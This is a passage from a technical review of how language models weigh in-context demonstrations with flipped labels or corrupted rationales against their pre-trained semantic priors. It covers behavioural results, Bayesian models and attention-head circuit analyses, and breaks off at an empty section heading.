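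An ordinary learner would have become equally sure. Suppose it starts out 99% confident that "positive" means praise, and each flipped demonstration is four times as likely if the meanings are swapped as if they aren't. The odds of a swap start at 1 to 99 and quadruple with each demonstration. After four demonstrations they are 256 to 99, a probability of 72%, and after ten the chance that "positive" still means praise is about 1 in 10,000. If the learner had started out 99.99% confident, it would have needed only three or four more demonstrations to become as sure of the swap. A strong prior slows this learner but doesn't limit how sure it can become, unless the prior gives the swap zero probability, which no number of demonstrations can raise.

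Telling the models about the flip didn't remove the gap. Kossen and colleagues tried opening the prompt with a statement that negative means positive and positive means negative, an instruction to ignore all prior knowledge, or an instruction to flip the meaning of all answers. The statement and the instruction to flip helped some models when there were few demonstrations. In long prompts none of the three helped, and LLaMa-2-70B responded surprisingly weakly throughout.

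The weak point in the argument is prompt length. The LLaMa and Falcon models had context windows of 2,048 tokens and LLaMa-2 had one of 4,096, which left room for between 13 and 140 demonstrations, depending on the task. A claim about what no number of demonstrations could do depends on the curves having flattened within that range, but they may still have been rising too slowly to notice.

The ceiling could be real if models discount older demonstrations. For their third hypothesis, Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to flipped labels partway through a prompt, or the other way round, and compared the models' answers once they had seen equal numbers of each. The models tended to follow whichever labels came last. If a model discounts older demonstrations, extra ones eventually add almost nothing. For example, if each demonstration counts 10% less than the one after it, even an endless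 prompt would carry only as much weight as ten undiscounted demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues don't make this connection, and testing it would require estimating how quickly the discount grows.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

Later models accept much longer prompts. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that performance kept improving with thousands of demonstrations on many datasets with many possible labels. So improvement doesn't always stop at 140 demonstrations, although learning a large set of labels is a different problem from overriding a prior about two or three.

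Agarwal and colleagues (2024) put flipped labels into such "many-shot" prompts, and later papers summarise the outcome differently. According to Krishna Kumar, it is hard to override label meanings in smaller models even with hundreds of examples. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), which studies how accuracy collapses when every demonstration has the same label, cites the same work as evidence that many-shot prompts can overcome biases. Both summaries can be right if the result depends on the model, but neither gives the number of demonstrations needed to make a model follow the flipped labels.

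In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) reused the flipped task, in which a model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative after the experimenters have permuted the three labels. In all their other tasks, they asked a model to answer as a particular persona would, and they added this one to check that their approach applies more widely.

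They describe learning from demonstrations with a formula that also suggests another reading of the plateau. If N is the number of demonstrations, then

log odds of the new behaviour = log prior odds + γ · N^(1−α)

where γ sets how much the demonstrations count and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly their value falls off. With α at zero, this is the ordinary learner from the example above. With a larger α, each further demonstration adds less, but the total never stops growing.

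In an invented example, a model has log prior odds of −6, γ is 3 and α is 0.75. The probability that it follows the flip is 5% after one demonstration, 50% after 16, 95% after 81 and 99.8% after 256. At 81 demonstrations, nearly all its answers are flipped, but its entropy is still 0.19 nats, close to the gap that LLaMa-2-70B showed on film reviews. Reducing the entropy to 0.02 nats would take another 175 demonstrations. An experimenter whose prompt ended at 81 could easily mistake the remaining entropy for a permanent effect of pre-training.

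If the formula holds for very long prompts, the gap in confidence should keep shrinking as demonstrations run into the thousands, whereas if the model steadily discounts older demonstrations, the gap should stop shrinking. Measuring entropy on film reviews with flipped labels at those lengths would distinguish the two.

More demonstrations don't help every model equally. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) repeated another of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks, in which a model reads 20 zeros and ones and has to write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the sequences right with 100 demonstrations, while Gemma-2 27B, a smaller open model, struggled to reach 2% with 300. The task has no strong prior to override, so a model can fail on a long prompt simply because it can't work out the rule.

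### Eight demonstrations, and a rate that has to be zero

Krishna Kumar, by contrast, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with at most eight demonstrations. The main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task. Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts can't override label meanings in models of this size.

This rate is zero whatever a model does, because no answer can match both the true label and the flipped one. The same is true of the study's tasks with three or four labels, because rotating the labels also changes every one. The result is therefore not evidence about whether small models can flip their answers.

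The accuracy figures are still usable. With two labels, any answer that isn't the true label is the flipped one, so the two shares add up to 100%. On film reviews with eight flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the flipped labels 52.6% of the time and with the true labels 47.4% of the time. The demonstrations neutralised its prior without overriding it. Here are the accuracies against the true labels for five of the models, where lower means that the model followed the flip more often:

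| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 90.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.2% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

Most of these models' scores were still changing quickly when the experiment stopped. Going from four demonstrations to eight lowered the two Llama models' scores by 29 and 21 points. With eight, the base model, which has had no instruction tuning, was well below chance. It scored 91.9% with eight true labels, so a complete reversal would have taken it to 8.1%, and it fell about 65% of the way there. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore override a semantic prior with only eight examples, at least on film reviews.

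Model size explains little within this range. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma hardly moved, while the 1-billion and 12-billion versions both moved further. The two Llama models differ only in instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned version stayed closer to the true labels on four of the five two-label tasks. The Falcon models that Kossen and colleagues tested show the same pattern. On the five tasks in the earlier table, the instruction-tuned version lost more from flipping in nine out of ten comparisons. Many of these differences are within the noise, but most are in the same direction. The earlier finding that instruction tuning makes a prior harder to override came from PaLM alone, and it now looks more general.

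In tasks with more than two labels, a fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the model is following its prompt, a distinction that two-label tasks can't show. On news topics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 85.6% with eight true labels and 43.9% with eight rotated ones. Only 20.8% of its answers matched the rotated labels, less than the 25% it would get by guessing, and the other 35% matched neither. The demonstrations greatly weakened the prior without teaching the model the new rule.

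Krishna Kumar also argues that correct demonstrations refine a prior instead of replacing it, because a model's answers mostly match the ones it gives without demonstrations. On film reviews, 89.8% match. But the model was 90.4% accurate without demonstrations and 92.5% accurate with them, so at least 83% of its answers had to match. The better test is a task on which the prior is poor, such as spotting duplicate questions. On that task, demonstrations raised accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4%, and only about a third of the correct answers were ones the model had given without them, which looks much more like replacement.

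### Which tasks flip

The strength of the prior matters most. The private messages are the clearest case, since there was no prior and swapping the labels did not reduce accuracy. Subjective sentences come close, with LLaMa-2 models of every size learning the flipped labels about as well as the ordinary ones. This fits the earlier finding that even the smallest models lost accuracy when Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels on this task. In Krishna Kumar's data, three models, including one with only a billion parameters, fell well below chance on hate speech, to about 35% accuracy. Without demonstrations these three were right only 30 to 41% of the time, so they had little useful prior to override.

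A weak prior also explains why some very small models appear to flip. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* tests seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 16 tasks about a supplied text, such as detecting hate speech. Three are transformers, which can access every earlier token directly, two are state-space models, which keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, and two are hybrids. The researchers flipped the labels in both the demonstrations and the answer key. With 32 demonstrations, all seven models scored 5.5 to 9.2 F1 points higher on the flipped task than with none (F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses).

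This shows that state-space models can learn an unfamiliar mapping from a prompt, but it isn't good evidence that they can override a prior. With no demonstrations, six of the seven models already scored higher against the flipped answers than the true ones, and the seventh scored about the same on both.

The researchers didn't flip their other group of tasks, most of which test stored knowledge, such as the capital of a country, but they did try demonstrations with wrong answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 25 with no demonstrations, 68 with 32 correct ones and 5 with 32 wrong ones. The model clearly had many of the answers stored, and the wrong demonstrations stopped it from giving them. This is a small piece of evidence for the recall reading of "weakens the prior", but the demonstrations caused the effect, without any written reasoning.

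The form of the new rule probably matters too. With two flipped labels, a model can always give the opposite of its usual answer, but with four rotated labels it must learn four separate changes. All ten models in the study by Kossen and colleagues lost at least 37 points on rotated news topics, including those that did well on flipped film reviews. The news articles are also longer than the film-review snippets, so fewer demonstrations fit in the prompt, and the study can't separate this effect from that of the rule.

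In some tasks, a model has to work out the answer before it can flip it. In Navigate, a set of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, the model reads directions such as "take 8 steps left" and says whether they lead back to the starting point. Bornschein and colleagues swapped "Yes" and "No" and gave the task to Gemma-2 27B. Prompting alone worked very poorly. Fine-tuning, which uses the examples to change the model's weights, worked much better, especially when the training text consisted of prompts with demonstrations.

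With fewer than ten examples, the model fine-tuned without demonstrations in its prompts outscored the methods that used them, but only because it was close to guessing. The methods that used demonstrations scored below chance because they solved the puzzle correctly and then gave the ordinary answer instead of the inverted one. Until a model learns the inversion, being better at the puzzle lowers its score because it gives the ordinary answer more reliably.

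Bornschein and colleagues also added a written notice that all the answers were flipped, which substantially improved both fine-tuning methods. Similar notices that Kossen and colleagues gave to models without fine-tuning had no lasting effect. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison only hints that a model may need some training before it can make full use of such a notice.

In nearly all of these results, the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning. Written reasoning could plausibly change the outcome on Navigate, because a model could write down the true answer and then reverse it. Bornschein and colleagues didn't test this on the flipped version of the task. In separate experiments on five ordinary BIG-Bench Hard tasks, they told Qwen3 models to answer without thinking, because they had observed that thinking didn't improve the results.

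## Theories and internal measurements of how examples compete with a prior

Counting a model's answers shows whether it followed the demonstrations or its prior, but not how it weighed the two. Some researchers have tried to derive the weighting from how models learn, and others have measured it inside the networks.

### Demonstrations as evidence in a sum

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the text that a model learns from. Most documents keep to one form. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it has worked out what kind of document it is reading, so pre-training rewards it for inferring this hidden "concept". Given a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", the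 model makes the same kind of inference and continues with "Polish". In symbols, for a finite list of concepts,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) · P(concept | prompt)

Each concept makes its own prediction, which counts in proportion to how probable the concept is, given the prompt.

For flipped film reviews, suppose that only two concepts matter, the ordinary meaning of the labels and the swapped one. Bayes' rule then reduces to addition, as it did for the ordinary learner in the previous section:

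log odds of the swap = log prior odds + n × evidence per demonstration

In an invented example, a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 against the swap, so the log prior odds are −ln 9, or about −2.2 nats. If each flipped demonstration adds 0.25 nats, eight add 2.0, which leaves the swap slightly less likely than not. Nine add 2.25, which makes it slightly more likely than not. After 16 demonstrations the probability of the swap is 86%, and after 32 it is 99.7%.

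A demonstration worth 0.25 nats is weak evidence, because the label shown is only slightly more likely under the swapped meaning (about 56%) than under the ordinary one (44%). At 95% and 5%, one demonstration would be worth 2.9 nats and would overturn the prior by itself. So a model that needs dozens of flipped demonstrations either started with a prior much stronger than 9 to 1 or gets very little evidence from each demonstration, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone.

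The sum explains why random labels, which cancel out, have little effect and why strong priors are harder to override. Xie and colleagues also proved that, as examples accumulate, an ideal model settles on the concept behind them, provided that each example carries enough information to outweigh the slightly misleading transitions between examples. These transitions are misleading because they are unlikely in ordinary text. In a real biography, for instance, "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German".

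Other observations don't fit the sum. It is the same whatever order the demonstrations come in, but when Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Kossen and colleagues likewise found that language models favour the most recent labels. In some of the artificial tasks, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the distracting structure of the prompt. The sum also doesn't predict that confidence levels off in long prompts with flipped labels.

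The proof also assumes that the model already has the demonstrated concept. The artificial text came from five concepts, and in-context learning failed when the prompts came from new ones. This makes the proof hard to apply to flipped labels, since ordinary text can't contain many film reviews that use "positive" to mean bad. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by recombining familiar parts, for example by applying a known operation, such as copying or reordering, to a known subject.

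The theory explains little about the effect of model size, because it assumes a model that has fitted its training text perfectly. Two such models would have the same prior and make the same predictions from the same prompt, whatever their sizes. Xie and colleagues report that a 16-layer network learned from prompts better than a 12-layer one (85% accuracy against 81%), although both predicted ordinary text equally well. The error margins overlap, so this is only a hint that size has an effect of its own.

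### Are large models better learners or easier to distract?

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies model size using two networks simple enough to solve exactly. Both rely on attention, which a transformer uses to move information from one token to another.

In one theory, by Shi and colleagues, a single attention layer is given examples of inputs paired with numbers and must predict the number for a new input. They measure the layer's size by the rank of a matrix, which here is the number of independent directions in the input that the layer can use. They prove that the best layer of rank r keeps the r directions along which inputs vary most and ignores the rest. They compare directions along which inputs vary a lot to words such as "positive" and "negative", and those along which inputs vary little to words such as "even"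 and "just".

Suppose the right answer depends only on directions that the smaller network already covers. A larger one, of rank r′, then has an extra error of about

(r′ − r) / M × (S + σ²)

where M is the number of examples in the prompt, S is the strength of the true signal and σ² is the variance of the errors in the labels. Take ranks of 4 and 12, 16 examples and a signal of 1. With perfect labels the extra error is 8/16 × 1 = 0.5, and label noise with a variance of 1 doubles it. With 160 examples instead of 16, the extra error is a tenth as large. The eight additional directions have nothing to do with the answer, but in a short prompt some of them will line up with the labels by chance, and the larger network treats the coincidence as information.

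The other network has two layers and several attention heads, units that each compute attention separately. Each input has a set of on/off features, and the label depends on whether two particular features match. Most tasks involve a few important features. Network size is measured by the number of heads, and the best small network uses a subset of the best large network's heads, enough to cover only the important features. With eight features, two of them important, the small network has four heads and the large one has eight. Both pick up the signal, but the small network lets through half as much noise, measured by its average squared value.

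By this account, a small language model resists flipped labels because it uses little of the information in the prompt, while a large one follows them because it uses more and is more easily distracted. Using more of the prompt helps when the answer depends on the less important features, but otherwise hurts.

These theorems don't closely match the flipping experiments, because the theorems are about random errors and a complete flip is systematic. Neither network has anything like a semantic prior to override. In the regression network's training, every task is exactly as common as its opposite, so flipping all the labels reverses its prediction, whatever the network's size. The other network's heads come in pairs with opposite signs, so flipping all the labels changes nothing at either size. The theory better fits prompts in which only some of the labels are wrong.

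Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on five two-label tasks, flipping a rising share of the labels in prompts of 16 examples. The larger models were more accurate with correct labels and lost more accuracy as more labels were flipped. The theory predicts this result, but it would be just as likely if large models were simply better at learning from a prompt. In a more specific test, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the examples. In its final layer, the 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the relevant sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both. This supports the explanation that larger models are more easily distracted, but the test compared only two models, and attention to a sentence doesn't establish that the sentence affects the answer.

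The results with unrelated labels are harder to explain as distraction. When Jerry Wei and colleagues used labels such as "foo" and "bar", every demonstration was informative and consistent, and the larger models got more answers right. Some large models may well be more distractible, but they also learned more of the mapping from inputs to labels.

### A lookup table built inside the prompt

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use demonstrations. Each line of the prompts has a sentence, an arrow and a label, except the last, which stops at the arrow. At every token, a transformer has a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed in only one place, copied some of these numbers from one prompt into the other, and measured how much the margin between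 the two labels changed.

The model first stores two things at each label token in the demonstrations: the label itself and the class of the sentence before it, such as "complaint" or "compliment". About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class there. When Gao and Gao replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class, the margin fell by 2.87 nats. Copying over only the part of the label tokens' representations that stores the class reproduced 2.35 nats of this drop. A new sentence of the same class and length had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the class rather than the wording.

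The model then classifies the new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, two heads in the 23rd and 24th layers do much of the classification. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the result with the classes in the slots and copy the labels that match. Removing twenty reader heads together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had no real effect. No single head adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a confident answer needs many of them.

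Readers retrieve little until some label has appeared twice. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Until a label repeats, most of the readers' attention goes to the first token of the prompt, which contains nothing useful to copy. The Bayesian sum, by contrast, counts every demonstration from the start.

Another two dozen heads suppress whichever label came last. Removing them nearly tripled the margin in Qwen3-4B but biased the model towards the most recent label. These heads help explain the order effects, because they counteract the reader heads' preference for recent slots, but the two don't cancel on every prompt. Reordering the demonstrations left the average margin unchanged but shifted the margin on half of the prompts by more than a nat.

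The readers' attention may also help explain the plateau. Gao and Gao expected more matching slots to attract more total attention, but found that this did not hold when they went from 12 demonstrations to 18. One strong reader gave 18% of its attention to the matching slots when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. If each reader has a fixed amount of attention, extra demonstrations mostly split it among more slots. Later demonstrations would then add less than earlier ones, although Kossen and colleagues saw confidence level off in prompts with far more than 18 demonstrations.

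In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) removed attention heads from Llama 3 8B to study the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had separated by changing labels. Removing the 3% of heads most involved in task recognition (recognising the set of labels) cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the 3% most involved in task learning (choosing between the labels) lowered accuracy by about 30 points, but most answers were still valid labels. The two abilities therefore depend on largely different heads.

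### Splitting the margin into demonstrations and word meaning

With unrelated labels, the lookup has no semantic prior to compete with. To add one, Gao and Gao rewrote the prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food" for sentences about animals and food, and then swapped the two labels to make flipped prompts. Each prompt had twelve demonstrations. They measured the margin in favour of the demonstrated label, so a positive margin on a flipped prompt means the model follows the swapped labels.

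Gao and Gao divide the margin into R, the contribution of the demonstrations, and P, the contribution of word meaning. With natural labels the two point the same way, and with flipped labels they oppose each other:

natural margin = R + P

flipped margin = R − P

R is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. Qwen3-4B had a natural margin of 5.40 nats and a flipped margin of 0.35, so R is about 2.87 and P about 2.52. The model was almost certain of its answer with natural labels, but the two influences nearly cancelled when the labels were flipped, leaving the demonstrated label with a probability of only 59%. R and P were also similar in size in the other two models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

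Gao and Gao repeated the measurement on four base models from the Qwen3 family. All figures are in nats:

| Parameters | Natural margin | Flipped margin | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

This largely explains the puzzling label-swapping results, in which the models expected to have the strongest priors were the most likely to go against them. As models in this family get larger, the influence of word meaning grows to 2.6 times its starting value, but the influence of the demonstrations grows to 3.6 times its starting value and overtakes it. The larger models follow flipped labels because the demonstrations now outweigh their stronger priors.

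The change is also gradual. The flipped margin rises with each increase in model size and goes from negative to positive between the two smallest models, though at 1.7 billion parameters it still can't be distinguished from zero. Accuracy alone would not have shown this steady growth. Because the comparison covers only four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, a sharper change could still occur in larger ones.

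The figures are also evidence against distraction as the main explanation. With the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar", the margin in favour of the right answer rose from 0.32 nats in the smallest model to 2.43 nats in the largest. Nothing in those prompts was misleading, so the larger models were making better use of good evidence.

R and P are convenient summaries, but any two margins have a sum and a difference, so they don't prove that a model contains two separate quantities and adds them. If demonstrations and word meaning were independent, R should be about the same as the margin with arbitrary labels. In Qwen3-4B, R is 2.87 nats and the arbitrary-label margins are about 1.6, so demonstrations have more influence when their labels are real words. Part of the reason seems to be that many more heads can copy a word like "animal" than an arbitrary token. When Gao and Gao kept only the heads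 they had identified using arbitrary labels, most of R disappeared in Qwen3-4B, and they had to add another 110 heads to recover it.

Their internal evidence does support some separation between R and P. The heads that look up labels account for R but not for P, which depends heavily on other parts of the network. In all three original models, many late heads lower P, and removing those that don't look up labels raised P by about 2 nats.

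Gao and Gao think these heads help explain the effect of size. They also call them brakes, but identify them by their effect on word meaning rather than on the latest label. When these heads are removed one at a time, their effects on P add up to 1.7 nats in the smallest Qwen3 model and 4.0 in the largest, and this total rises with the flipped margin. But the combined effect of the readers also rises at every size, and with only four models, almost anything that grows with size will appear to match the margin. The researchers also screened 640 heads in each of the two larger models and only 288 in each of the smaller ones, which could account for some of the increase. The evidence that R grows relative to P is much stronger than the evidence for why it does.

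The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B had an R of 7.30 and a P of 6.75, both roughly two and a half times as large as in the base model. Jerry Wei and colleagues inferred the same two increases from PaLM, but here the balance shifted only slightly towards the prior, with the ratio of P to R rising from 0.88 to 0.92. The flipped margin also rose slightly, to 0.55 nats, so instruction tuning didn't make this model any less likely to follow the flipped labels.

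### Right answers that later layers overwrite

Researchers can also track how an answer forms across layers with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to its state after an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used the logit lens on eleven models with between 410 million and 20 billion parameters. Their prompts had up to 40 demonstrations, with labels that were either all correct or all systematically swapped.

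In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and exchanged labels. Past a certain depth, which was nearly the same across tasks for any given model, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with exchanged ones. In GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model from the random-label experiments, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. With exchanged labels, the full model scored 37.4% on average, but 47.7% when the researchers switched off everything after layer 16. With correct labels, switching those layers off lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

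Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking, a term that refers to extra layers of computation, not written reasoning. They found it in models of every size they tested, with and without instruction tuning, but its strength varied a lot. Switching off late layers raised the score by 10 points in GPT-J, less than 3 in GPT2-XL and less than 1 in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 points on each score.

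Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads they call false induction heads. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. A false induction head attends to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the new input and makes those labels more probable, even though they are wrong. They identified five such heads in GPT-J using a toy task about vegetables, sports and animals. Removing these heads closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and exchanged labels, averaged over 14 other datasets, and did little harm when the labels were correct.

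These heads do much the same thing as the readers that Gao and Gao describe, and "false" describes the labels in the prompt, not the heads themselves. When the labels are correct, the prior and the demonstrations favour the same answer, so a model can lose some of its lookup heads and still answer correctly. That would explain why removing the five heads did so little harm, even if they also help copy correct labels.

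The early answers seem to come from the semantic prior, the model's existing knowledge of what the label words mean. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in incorrect film-review demonstrations, stopping at the middle layers no longer gave better than random accuracy.

Liu observed a more extreme version of this in small models. All eight demonstrations carried the same label, such as "cat", and the model then had to label a description of a dog. Six models with 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters got between 0% and 12% of these right, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations included both labels. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed the right answer nearly 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but 0% of the time by layer 14.

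That drop is harder to interpret because Llama-3.2-1B also fell from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49% by the end on the comparison prompts, which had correct, balanced demonstrations. So about half of the loss occurs without misleading labels, perhaps because even good demonstrations can disrupt the predictions of a model this small. The evidence from Pythia-1B is stronger. Copying the attention output of three layers from a balanced prompt into an all-"cat" prompt raised the probability of "dog" from 5% to 43%, almost the same as with the balanced prompt itself.

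Liu argues that several of these results contradict the Bayesian account, but some are weaker evidence than others. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. Liu interprets this as a sudden commitment rather than a smooth update. But a Bayesian learner should behave in much the same way, because a single "dog" label rules out the rule "always answer cat", while eight "cat" labels are consistent with it.

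Liu also labeled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog", whereas Liu expects a Bayesian learner to ignore the nonsense and return to sensible answers. But a learner could reasonably conclude that the answers come from the five words it has been shown. The low probability of "dog" is also less surprising given that, in a four-label version of the task, three models gave the right word a probability of 0.2% or less with no demonstrations, while still ranking it above the other labels at least 80% of the time.

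The effect of order is a better objection. Placing one correct "dog" example last, after seven "cat" labels, raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while placing the same example first had no effect. A sum in which each demonstration's value doesn't depend on its position can't produce both results.

Liu's remaining argument is that a Bayesian learner wouldn't work out the right answer and then discard it. The lookup described by Gao and Gao suggests another interpretation. A model has to classify the new sentence before it can find the matching label. If it represents the class "negative" in much the same way as the word "negative", the logit lens will show the right answer at that point. The right answer in the middle layers could then be a step towards the answer the examples demonstrate, rather than a conclusion the model later rejects. This can't fully explain the results for prompts with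 identical labels, which contain no matching label to find.

### Adding one to every sum

The same sequence is easier to see in arithmetic, because the ordinary answer is a necessary step. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asked for 3+3, where the examples imply 7 instead of the 6 expected from the prior. All six models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to add the extra one at least some of the time, and more examples always helped. Llama 3 8B and the largest model, Phi-4, were nearly perfect after eight examples.

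Eight examples can override the prior for ordinary addition, which must be very strong, yet some models keep their prior after 32 film reviews with flipped labels. The Bayesian calculation suggests a reason. If a model starts at 999 to 1 against the new rule, the prior is worth 6.9 nats, so eight examples need to supply only about 0.9 nats each to offset it. An example like 1+1=3 should supply far more than that, because ordinary arithmetic never produces it. A flipped label on a film review is weaker evidence of a new rule, because reviews are more ambiguous and real datasets contain some odd labels.

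Ye and colleagues then examined the internals of Gemma-2 9B, which got 86% of the off-by-one sums right with 16 examples. They replaced the output of six attention heads in the later layers with what the same heads produce after ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. The model had evidently kept its knowledge of arithmetic, and the examples had added a correction on top of it.

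In their explanation, the early layers compute the ordinary sum. When the next token in a demonstration is one higher than that sum, some heads record the discrepancy, and the six later heads carry it forward to the new sum. Each of the six supplies part of the correction. For example, one raises the probability of the next number up, while another raises the probability of all the larger digits. Together with three weaker heads, they add one to the number the model was about to give. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they found don't fully account for the behaviour.

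The same six heads also help the model shift the letters of multiple-choice answers and encode letters by moving them along the alphabet. This resembles Xie and colleagues' suggestion that models recombine familiar parts. A model that can combine addition with a general-purpose shift can do off-by-one addition even if its training data didn't include it.

Conditional corrections are much harder. In base 8, some two-digit sums look the same as in base 10, and others need one or both digits adjusted. Even with 32 examples, Gemma-2 9B still gave the base-10 answer in 68 of 100 cases where both digits needed adjusting and in 83 of 100 where only the last digit did. It had partly learned to shift answers, but not when to shift them. The rotated news topics that all ten models failed on in the study by Kossen and colleagues may be difficult for a similar reason.

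The researchers took all of these measurements on direct answers, at the end of the prompt, where the next token is the label or the sum. A rationale adds many tokens before the answer, and the heads can attend to those as well as to the demonstrations. Later heads can copy from a rationale that mentions the flip, while a rationale that follows the prior puts the ordinary answer just before the model's final answer. Either could change the balance between R and P, and neither the theories nor the measurements show which is more likely.

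## Corrupted worked examples: do they overturn the prior when the model reasons?

Nearly all the flipped-label experiments so far used direct answers, so they can't show whether written reasoning makes a prior easier to overturn. Other researchers have added rationales to the demonstrations and corrupted either the rationale or the answer. A bad rationale with a correct answer shows the model a wrong way to reason, which mainly affects P(r | X, q) in the earlier notation. A sound rationale with a wrong answer shows it that answers don't follow from the reasoning, which mainly affects P(a | X, q, r).

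### Bad reasoning with right answers

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) manually rewrote the rationales in prompts for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Bamboogle, whose questions require a model to combine several facts. In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The sound original adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid rewrite calculates that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same correct answer.

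OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered 48.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly with eight sound demonstrations, 39.5% with eight invalid ones and 15.4% with no rationales. On Bamboogle, its F1 score was 45.2 with sound rationales, 39.4 with invalid ones and 20.6 with none. Wang, Min and colleagues describe the invalid rationales as keeping 80% to 90% of the performance achieved with sound ones. The fairer measure is the gain over answering directly, without rationales, and the invalid rationales kept about three quarters of that gain.

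The model didn't copy the bad reasoning. When it reached a right answer, its rationale was almost always sound, and it made the same kinds of mistakes as it did after good demonstrations. Wang, Min and colleagues concluded that the model had mostly learned to reason in pre-training, and that the demonstrations showed it what a worked answer should look like. They also note that if the task was to continue a pattern of invalid reasoning, the model failed at it, so it may rely too heavily on what it already knows.

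They repeated the GSM8K test on three more models. In the last column, the rationale and its numbers come from a different problem. For example, a question about Leah's chocolates is paired with an explanation about the length of someone's hair.

| Model | No rationales | Sound | Invalid | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 11.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 16.2% |
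| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 16.4% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

The irrelevant rationales show that demonstrations can still do a lot of harm. Text-davinci-002 did worse with them than with no rationales, and in 15 of the 20 outputs the researchers read, it also wrote an irrelevant rationale. The model seems to have taken its subject matter from the demonstrations and its logic from pre-training. However, this condition doesn't test rationales alone, because the demonstrated answers also changed to fit the other problem.

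None of the corrupted demonstrations hurt Flan-PaLM, whose instruction tuning had included worked solutions to arithmetic and factual questions. Wang, Min and colleagues see a general trend that models with more prior knowledge of a task are hurt less by such corruption. This agrees with the flipped-label results for the same two PaLM families, in which instruction tuning made the prior harder to override.

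Critics objected that such findings came from too few tasks, which were also too easy. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) ran a test on BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest tasks in a large benchmark, in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*. They found that logically invalid rationales improved performance about as much as valid ones, and that some rationales in earlier researchers' supposedly sound prompts contained logical errors.

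### Where a few bad rationales do damage

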